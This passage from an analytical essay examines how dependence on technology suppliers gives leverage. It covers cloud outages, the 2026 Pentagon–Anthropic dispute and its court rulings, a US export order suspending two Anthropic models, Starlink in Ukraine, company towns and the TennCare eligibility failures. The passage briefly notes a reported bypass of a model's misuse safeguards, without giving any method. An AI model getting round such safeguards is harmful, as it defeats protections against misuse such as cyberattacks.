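The Norwegian trial had so few doctors that it could have missed a modest decline, and the less experienced group was still learning, which might have hidden one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, but learning over time might have hidden a decline there too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

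The two results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors, whose unaided work got worse, were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the main effect is on attention, it could fade within weeks. That would be reassuring about a permanent loss of skill, but much less so about an outage, which happens while people are still used to working with AI.

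Every doctor in both studies had learned to do colonoscopies without AI. A caseworker who joined the benefits office after it started using AI summaries may never have read a thirty-page medical file from beginning to end. That caseworker would have no old skill to recover, and I know of no good reason to expect them to learn it in one week without AI.

### What customers did afterwards

These failures show dependence, at least while they lasted, but they don't show that a supplier could gain from it. Amazon had strong reasons to repair the address book quickly, and it didn't ask HMRC for a higher price first. Unlike in an accident, a supplier that withdraws its service on purpose can choose when to do so and set a condition for restoring it.

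What customers got after the failure is a better test of leverage. If they could have left easily, some of the angry ones would probably have done so, and the supplier would probably have paid the others or improved their terms to keep them.

Amazon's customers mostly stayed. Engineers discussed leaving the public cloud (InfoQ, 2025), but Amazon's cloud revenue was 24% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. HMRC, whose login page had failed in October, awarded Amazon its uncontested ten-year contract the following March. Earl Russell told the Lords that Amazon's share price hadn't moved, and asked whether the government and consumers were paying for the outage instead.

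Customers get little compensation under Amazon's standard terms. DynamoDB was down for 2 hours and 52 minutes, or about 0.4% of October, which entitles customers to a credit of 10% of the month's bill for the database. An office that spent £10,000 on it could claim £1,000, however badly the day's disruption had affected its staff and the public. Amazon promised technical fixes and turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it had made them. The Independent reported that MPs on the Treasury Committee pressed for stronger obligations, asking why the government hadn't designated Amazon a critical third party, a status that lets regulators step in to make important suppliers to the financial sector more resilient.

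Staying with Amazon after its outage could be a sign of lock-in, but it could also be sensible. Microsoft's cloud failed nine days later, and PublicTechnology lists Heathrow Airport and NatWest among the organisations affected. A customer who had switched from Amazon to Microsoft in between would have suffered both outages.

CrowdStrike gave its customers more, offering them extra products and flexible payment terms, and it kept about 97% of its subscription revenue. The offer was a real concession, but a customer that builds its security around the free products will find it harder to leave later. Cash compensation was much harder to get. Delta Air Lines sued for more than $500 million in losses, while CrowdStrike argued that the contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case go ahead.

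It is too early to know what Microsoft's customers will do about November 2026.

Change Healthcare lost customers when some hospitals began sending their bills through competitors such as Availity, and UnitedHealth then had to try to win them back. The outage lasted several weeks, which gave hospitals a reason to switch and time to do it, though most found switching difficult.

Of the failed suppliers, Change Healthcare also came closest to using its customers' dependence as leverage. Hospitals that couldn't send bills ran short of cash, and UnitedHealth offered them loans. The hospitals' trade body objected that the original loan agreement let UnitedHealth demand repayment within five business days and change the terms just by giving notice. Most hospitals couldn't easily switch suppliers, but after they complained publicly and the government applied pressure, UnitedHealth eased the terms.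 It eventually lent about $9 billion without interest.

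## Who can withdraw or restrict the service

The suppliers in those failures did not mean to stop serving their customers, but in 2026 the US government twice cut off access to Anthropic's models on purpose. In February it ordered its own agencies to stop using them, and in June it ordered the company to stop serving foreigners. In earlier disputes over Starlink's satellites and Microsoft's software, the companies made such decisions themselves, or at least carried them out.

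### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use let the military analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person approving each attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see what the department did with the model.

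In autumn 2025 the US defence department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI can do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

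Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was mostly about whether a supplier may forbid uses the law allows.

The department had become nervous after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

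Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created mainly with sabotage in mind, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, and the second that it was too important to lose, but both increased the pressure on Anthropic to agree.

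Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that used it in their work, like the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two or three days later (the two courts give different dates), the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September.

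Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Treasury, the State Department and the government's personnel office began cutting off Claude within days, as did some agencies closer to essential services. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, suspended access on 3 March, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibited the model. Three days after Trump's order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency would ideally do before cutting off a supplier. The California ruling mentions no hospital or benefits service that stopped. This is consistent with these agencies using Claude without depending on it, although the judge had little reason to look for such failures.

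Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the dispute. It still kept its two restrictions. The Pentagon could proceed without Anthropic's agreement because OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. Neither side could force the other to accept its terms, since Anthropic had other customers and the Pentagon had another supplier. A public body with no second supplier ready would have been in a much weaker position, as would a provider that earned most of its money from defence.

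### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress wrote it to deal with hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the company's constitutional right to free speech by retaliating against it for public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

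Lin also considered what a provider can do to a model after delivering it. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model installed on the department's systems. A new version replaces the old one only after the department and its cloud suppliers test it and the department approves it.

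The government then dropped the claim about switching Claude off in mid-operation and argued that Anthropic might hide flaws in a future version. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the case against Anthropic rested on distrust. Lin doubted that the distrust was genuine. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal, and in April officials were discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

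The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans around a tool does need to know that using it won't start a dispute with the company that made it. But the department could have removed that uncertainty by buying from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allowed.

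The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. It applied a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law's definition of this risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

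Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department couldn't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". He also held that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, he disagreed with Lin and found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

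The two courts mostly agreed about the technology. The Pentagon's copy of Claude would have kept working after a dispute, but it would have become outdated. An office that summarises letters might manage with an old model for years, but a military unit whose opponents had newer models would want a replacement much sooner. Each replacement would contain the provider's latest choices about what the model should and shouldn't do.

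Most public services are more exposed than the Pentagon was, because they use the model over the internet without a copy of their own and rarely have a testing team that must approve a new version before it is used.

But the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI provider, because they all train new versions of their models and nobody fully understands how the models work. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes government lawyers calling AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them like physical hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May. If opacity and regular updates are enough, the department can threaten any provider with the same designation.

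Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that Anthropic's conduct fell outside the 2018 law. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read the word as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She had already called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing (Whitford, 2026).

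CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, which are now less sure what might count as a supply chain risk. CCIA's reaction is unsurprising, since it had supported Anthropic in court and its members sell to the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still going in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s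 Case Next?*). In the meantime the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Lin's ruling doesn't affect it, because the two designations are separate actions under different laws.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control directive covering its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

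Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown, and Anthropic's statement says only that it acted "to ensure compliance". VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* adds that the company couldn't reliably apply a nationality test in real time. That is plausible, since a hospital in Ohio may employ nurses from Canada and the Philippines, and Anthropic couldn't tell from the hospital's account which of them was typing.

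Every service using either model lost it, including American ones, while all of Anthropic's other models kept running. Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June, according to VPNCentral, so customers had had only three days to build on them. A hospital or benefits office that had switched to Fable 5 could presumably go back to the model it had used the week before. The cut-off ended on 30 June and 1 July, after nearly three weeks, which is longer than the one-week test of dependence. But the test would have been much harder if the order had covered every version of Claude, because Copilot and the other products that contain Claude could all have lost functions on the same evening.

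The directive gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. The company said the bypass it had seen was narrow and had revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, and the directive gives outsiders little to compare with its account.

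For governments that buy American AI, the episode can look like a test of a kill switch. One letter cut off allied hospitals, banks and ministries from the best available models by the end of the day. The order made no exception for allies and gave them no notice. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the US law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to advanced AI.

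But the order may have had nothing to do with allies. It named no country and made no demands of any foreign government. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, and in practice it cut off Americans too. Export controls apply to foreigners by design, so an official worried about a model's safeguards may have used them because they were the quickest legal tool available. AllThings.How reports that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. It is a weak source, but if the report is right, the order was aimed mainly at the company.

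The security explanation of the government's motive seems more likely. But it offers little reassurance to a health minister in an allied country, because a US government that can switch off a model within hours over a software flaw could also do so during a trade dispute, and hospitals would lose the same service.

### Starlink in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army and many of its hospitals and power companies came to rely on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine had no comparable substitute.

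Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea in September 2022, and that this stopped Ukrainian drone boats from attacking the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. Musk later said he would have turned coverage on if the US president had told him to.

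In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious case. Its sources said that Musk ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Kherson, and that troops suddenly lost communications. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say which parts were wrong. A few months before the report, Musk had written that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine.

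CNN reported that in September 2022 SpaceX also told the Pentagon it couldn't keep funding the service and asked the department to take over the funding, at a cost of close to $400 million for the next year. After the request became public, Musk said SpaceX would carry on anyway, and by June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract with the company. Asking for payment once a country depends on the service resembles hold-up, but SpaceX had given away part of the service in an emergency, and it would be harsh to treat every donor who later asks for payment as an extortionist.

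If the reporting is correct, the US government made the clearest attempt at leverage, using a service that SpaceX supplied. In February 2025 Reuters cited three sources who said that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for access to its critical minerals. Musk called the story false. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement at the end of April, but it also needed American weapons and intelligence, so nobody can say how much Starlink contributed.

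### Microsoft's three cut-offs

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who had sought an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but that it had been in contact with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

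Microsoft's wording doesn't make clear whether the company or the court disconnected Khan. Either way, the sanctions were the cause, because an American company risks penalties for serving someone on the list. The sanctions didn't produce the result Washington wanted from the court. In July the court's judges rejected Israel's request to withdraw the warrant for the prime minister, and by October the court was preparing to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source product.

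That same July, Microsoft stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian company with about 8% of the country's oil-refining capacity. The European Union had just sanctioned Nayara because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Staff lost access to their email and files on 22 July. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European sanctions when neither US nor Indian law required it to. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July. It said it was talking to the EU about how to keep the service going, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason it restored access.

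Microsoft also decided to withdraw services from part of the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence for parts of the story. On 25 September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

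Microsoft, like Anthropic, was enforcing its terms of use against a military customer. The effect was small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's. An Israeli official said the decision had caused no operational damage.

### Who gave way

| Case | Who decided | Who lost access | For how long | Who gave way |
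|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in US agencies, 2026 | US government, as the customer | Agencies and some contractors | Judge suspended most measures after four weeks; one designation remains | Neither side |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government for foreigners, Anthropic for everyone else | All customers | 18 or 19 days | Anthropic, the same day |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | SpaceX | Ukrainian drone boats | Coverage never began | Ukraine |
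| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters; SpaceX disputes the report | Ukrainian troops | Unclear | No known demand |
| Criminal Court prosecutor, 2025 | US government, through sanctions | One official | No reported return | Neither; he changed provider |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft, citing EU sanctions | An Indian refining company | About a week | Microsoft |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | One unit, for some services | No reported return | Neither; the unit moved its data |

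The companies in these cases mostly cut people off to enforce their own rules or to avoid breaking someone else's. Apart from SpaceX's request for money, none of them is known to have used a cut-off to get something from a customer. The sample is biased, because a threat that works in private goes unreported. But there is stronger public evidence of governments using a provider's customers as leverage than of providers doing so for their own benefit.

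A provider's ability to resist its home government depends on whether the government is acting as a customer or a regulator. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms as a customer and sued, but when the government acted as a regulator in June, the company obeyed within hours while openly disagreeing. A company risks prosecution if it ignores an export order or a sanctions list, but normally risks only the sale if it turns down a contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling narrows this difference, because a provider that refuses the Pentagon's terms may now lose far more than one contract.

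States benefited from being large and from having alternative providers. The United States could replace Anthropic with OpenAI. The EU's sanctions reached Nayara, an Indian refiner, through Microsoft, which had too much business in Europe to ignore them. India is a large market with its own courts, and Nayara was back online in about a week. Israel is a small country, but its military unit could move to another cloud provider and lost little.

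Ukraine had neither a large market nor a substitute for Starlink. It could ask SpaceX to extend coverage and find allies to help pay (Poland has paid for thousands of terminals), but it couldn't make Musk agree. Most small states that buy AI from American companies are in a milder version of that position. They can negotiate price and terms of use, but the provider can't promise that the US government won't restrict or withdraw the service.

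Microsoft went further than most providers in April 2025, when it promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise could be valuable against an order that takes effect slowly. But Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the same day that the company received its letter, and a lawsuit filed the next morning would have come too late for a hospital that needed the model that night. Some European governments are therefore paying for public models of their own. Others want a duty to serve that would stop providers from refusing lawful customers, but if the US government ordered an American company to suspend service, the company would have to disobey either that order or the European law.

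## Company towns and people who cannot choose the supplier

A hospital or ministry that distrusts its AI provider can look for another, even if the search is slow and expensive, but its patients and claimants don't get to choose the supplier. Company towns offer some evidence of how businesses treat people who have few alternatives, and of what makes those businesses behave better.

In a company town, usually beside a mine, mill or factory, one firm was both employer and landlord. It often owned the shop and the streets as well, and sometimes paid the policeman. A miner in a company house who quarrelled with the boss could lose his job and his home in the same week. At Matewan, West Virginia, in May 1920, detectives working for a coal company evicted the families of miners who had joined a union. Ten people died in the gunfight that followed.

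### Pullman

Pullman, near Chicago, was more comfortable than most company towns. George Pullman's company built luxury railway carriages and ran them on about three-quarters of the country's railway mileage. In 1880 it bought 500 acres and built a factory there, along with brick workers' houses that had running water and good sewers. *The Pullman Strike of 1894* (Hannon, 2010) reports a death rate in the town of 7 to 15 per thousand between 1881 and 1895, when the average for American cities was about 22. The company kept out saloons and refused to sell any land to its workers.

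The company's control had limits. In *The Strike at Pullman*, the company's president, Pullman, and its second vice-president, Wickes, pointed out that the town had always been under the laws of a neighbouring village or of Chicago. Independent traders ran the shops, and residents could buy their food elsewhere. The rents "caused no complaint" before June 1893, according to *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, part of the United States Strike Commission's inquiry into the later strike.

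In 1893 a depression cut the demand for carriages. The company laid off workers, shortened hours and reduced wages, but it kept rents the same.

| | 1893 | 1894 |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily pay of skilled shop workers, April | $2.63 | $2.03 |
| Company's wage bill, year to July | $7.2 million | $4.5 million |
| Dividends to shareholders, year to July | $2.5 million | $2.9 million |
| Average monthly rent of a workers' tenement | $10 | $10 |

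The pay and rent figures are the company's own, and the wage bill and dividends come from the commission. A story went round that one man had worked twelve ten-hour days for $9.07 and owed $9 of it in rent. Pullman and Wickes checked the records and replied that the man, a painter called T. R. Davis, had worked only about 44 hours in that half-month. They meant this as a rebuttal, but it confirmed that a tenant on short hours could owe the company nearly everything it paid him. (Some tenants with large rents took in lodgers to help pay them.)

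In the company's defense, it had accepted contracts at a loss to keep the shops open, and its houses were earning 3.82% a year when it had hoped for 6%. The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike* put the rents 20% to 25% above those for similar homes nearby, but that comparison left out the sewers and the parks. But the company's net loss on those contracts between August 1893 and May 1894 was about $52,000, less than 2% of that year's dividends. Cutting the rent on 1,200 tenements by a fifth would have cost about $29,000 a year, or 1% of the dividends.

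Workers were free to live elsewhere, but about two-thirds of the 3,284 shop workers lived in the town. The company stressed that fewer than a third (1,026) were its tenants, but another 1,135 lodged there. The commission found that many stayed because they expected the company to favour its tenants when work was short. Skilled workers felt freer to move out, according to Hannon.

In May 1894 a committee of workers asked the company to restore the old wages, and it refused. The next day three committee members lost their jobs. The company called this an ordinary lay-off, but the workers saw it as a broken promise. They went on strike on 11 May, against the advice of their union, the American Railway Union.

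The company refused every request for arbitration, arguing that whether it was losing money was a question of fact and so could not be arbitrated. On 26 June the union began a boycott of trains with Pullman carriages, and within four days about 125,000 railway workers had stopped work. The federal government obtained a court order against the boycott and sent troops to Chicago over the Illinois governor's objections. The United States Strike Commission's *Losses and Crimes During the Pullman Dispute* lists twelve people shot dead in and around the city. The union's leaders went to jail, and the boycott collapsed in July. Workers who wanted their jobs back had to leave the union, according to the United States Strike Commission's *The American Railway Union*.

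The commission concluded that the company had a legal right to keep its rents, but that "some slight concession" on them would probably have averted the strike if the company had also kept its promise not to punish the committee. It also credited the company with some leniency, since tenants owed about $70,000 in unpaid rent by the end and the company had evicted nobody. This fits the idea that a landlord who is also the employer can influence people without carrying out a threat, though the commission had better evidence that tenants feared losing their jobs than that they feared eviction.

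On 24 October 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against the Pullman company in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*, with three justices dissenting. The state's attorney general had argued that a charter to make railway carriages gave the company no power to own a town. The company replied that it had to build houses because there were almost none nearby. The majority answered that private builders and shopkeepers would soon have come to a site so close to Chicago, although it accepted that a remote mine or sawmill might need to house its workers. The majority called a town wholly owned by a corporation "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions".

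Most of the houses were sold in 1907, and residents had the first option to buy, according to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*. The ruling would be of little use against a large company today, because modern charters usually allow any lawful business.

### Scrip and the company store

Many coal companies went further than Pullman and issued their own money, called scrip. It usually took the form of metal tokens that miners could spend at the company's store. ADP's *Coal company scrip paid to miners often left them deep in debt* connects scrip with the song "Sixteen Tons", in which a miner owes his soul to the company store.

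A miner who ran short before payday could draw some of his wages early in scrip. If he had earned $40 and drawn $25, he received $15 in cash at the end of the month, less his rent and other charges. An outside shop might accept scrip at 80 cents on the dollar, so $10 in scrip bought $8 of goods there. The company store could therefore charge almost 25% more than the outside shop and still be cheaper for a miner paying in scrip.

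In *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?* (1986), the economic historian Price Fishback tested how far companies used this power. He starts from the idea that a miner choosing a job compares the whole package of wages, rent and store prices. If a mine's store costs a family $3 a month more, the mine has to pay about $3 more in wages, or miners will go to the next mine. He then compared this prediction with evidence from non-union coalfields in the early 1900s, including prices at company and independent stores and what miners received on payday.

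Company stores generally charged prices similar to those at independent stores nearby. Stores at isolated mines sometimes charged more, but higher wages may have made up for it. Most miners weren't in debt to the store, and few received all their pay in scrip. In a later passage quoted in the essay *Unfettered*, Fishback finds that company rents were similar to or lower than those in many cities. By owning the houses, mining companies also kept outside landlords from overcharging miners who had nowhere else to live.

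These are averages, and Fishback found that conditions varied with how easily miners could get other work. During a slump, a miner could be much worse off than the average. Families could also be evicted during a strike, even where store prices were normal.

### United Fruit in Costa Rica

The United Fruit Company, an American banana producer, held a large land concession in Costa Rica from the late nineteenth century until 1984. It was notorious for its political power in Central America, and it lobbied the US government against the Guatemalan government that a CIA-backed coup overthrew in 1954. One might expect its plantations to have left poverty behind.

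Méndez and Van Patten found the opposite in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (2022). They used Costa Rican census records with household locations from 1973 to 2011 to compare people just inside the old company boundary with people just outside it. If the company had taken the best land, its side would have been richer anyway, so they studied land whose allocation had nothing to do with how promising it was. This made the company the main difference between the two sides.

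Living standards were higher on the company's side, and some of the advantage lasted for decades after the company left. An earlier version of *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* reported that the probability of being poor was 29% lower there. Méndez and Van Patten attribute the gain largely to schools and hospitals. The company's records show that it worried about attracting and keeping enough workers, and it invested more where workers could move away more easily.

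A "monopsony" is a market with one dominant buyer, in this case of labour. Ramondo (2020), an economist who commented on the study at a conference, summarised its argument that workers' mobility and an attractive outside option offset the company's monopsony power. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Méndez and Van Patten say that if workers can't easily leave, a large foreign employer can instead make both the local area and the wider economy worse off.

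Pullman fits this explanation fairly well. The landlord and the rents were the same before and after June 1893, but the depression made it much harder to find another job. Wages fell across the country at the same time, so workers would have suffered some of the hardship even without a company town. Fishback's work on coal and Méndez and Van Patten's work on bananas are better evidence because they compare places where workers had more choice with places where they had less.

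Being able to leave protects people best against things they can see. A recruit could look at the houses in Pullman before taking a job there, but was less likely to ask about the company doctor. The doctor treated injured workers for free, took written statements from them about the cause of the injury, urged them to accept the company's offer, and usually testified for the company if they sued. The commission found no evidence that he had abused his position, but few people would choose an employer based on its doctor's role. A claimant whose benefits office records her conversations with an AI system may also not know who can use those records.

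### Free speech on a private pavement

Someone who couldn't leave a company town might still have rights against its owner. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1946 decision in *Marsh v. Alabama* concerned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile owned by the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation. The town had ordinary streets and shops, and the company paid a deputy sheriff to police it. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature on the sidewalk when the company told her to stop. She refused, and Alabama convicted her of trespass.

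The US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that Alabama couldn't use trespass law to punish Marsh, even though the First Amendment protects free speech against the government and a private owner can normally tell a visitor to leave. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Marsh v. Alabama (1946)*, Justice Hugo Black reasoned that an owner who opens property to the public accepts limits on what he can do with it, and that people in company towns need information as much as other citizens do.

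In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to pickets at a shopping centre, which it compared to a town's business district. But in *Lloyd Corp. v. Tanner* (1972) it let a shopping centre exclude people handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War, and in *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976) it said that the 1968 decision was no longer law. *Marsh* now applies only when a company runs something very close to a whole town.

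Online platforms don't meet that test. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by PragerU, a conservative media organisation, that YouTube had violated the First Amendment by restricting its videos. The court accepted that YouTube is enormously popular but held that hosting speech on a private platform didn't make it a government. An AI provider that summarises medical letters does even less of what a town does, so *Marsh* probably wouldn't help a claimant who wanted to sue the provider. The claimant would have a stronger case against the benefits office, which is part of the government and has to follow the Constitution whoever supplies its software.

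### Tennessee's Medicaid system

In March 2019 Tennessee introduced a computer system to decide who qualified for TennCare, its Medicaid program. Deloitte and other contractors built it for more than $400 million, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid*. The system was ordinary automated software and did not use a language model. It often failed to load the right data or assigned people to the wrong household, and then made the wrong decision about their health coverage.

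People who had lost cover filed a class action in 2020. On 26 August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that the state had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) begins by saying that poor and disabled people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits they are entitled to. In a passage quoted by Tennessee Lookout, Crenshaw wrote that the state "sat on its hands for months" before fixing errors that had wrongly ended disabled people's cover.

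StateScoop describes the software as partly to blame, and the claims also covered the conduct of officials. Grusin and Edwards (2024), in *Case Explainer*, add that the state sent people faulty notices and made it hard to get a hearing. Their organisation helped to bring the case, but the judge agreed with much of its criticism. Better software would have prevented some of the wrong decisions, and better-run appeals could have caught many of the others.

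A patient on TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, had less choice in 2019 than a coal miner in a company town. The miner could look for work at another mine, and the mine owner needed miners. The patient couldn't use another eligibility system without moving to another state, and a state doesn't lose money when someone drops out of Medicaid. Patients and pupils are usually in a similar position, although families with money can sometimes pay for a private hospital or school.

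The public body that chooses the supplier escapes most of the harm from a bad choice. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year and can buy one system for $26 million or another for $28 million. The cheaper system wrongly refuses 2,000 people and the better one 1,000. If each wrongly refused person loses $3,000, the cheaper system costs claimants an extra $3 million. The agency saves $2 million in fees and also keeps the $3 million in unpaid benefits, unless people appeal and win. A conscientious official would still buy the better system, but would have to defend the higher bill to a finance ministry that may never hear from the 1,000 additional people the cheaper system would have refused.

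The federal judge held Tennessee responsible for those errors. The defendant was TennCare's director, not Deloitte. Such a ruling is stronger protection than anything Pullman's tenants had, but it came more than four years after the lawsuit, and someone who needs insulin can't wait that long.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's users did choose their supplier. The company runs chatbots with invented personalities, which many people use for companionship, and anyone could stop talking to them at any time. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and put its business, including its users' private chats, up for sale.

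*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI chat data. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The attorneys general said the data linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Some people had confided in chatbots that posed as therapists or doctors.

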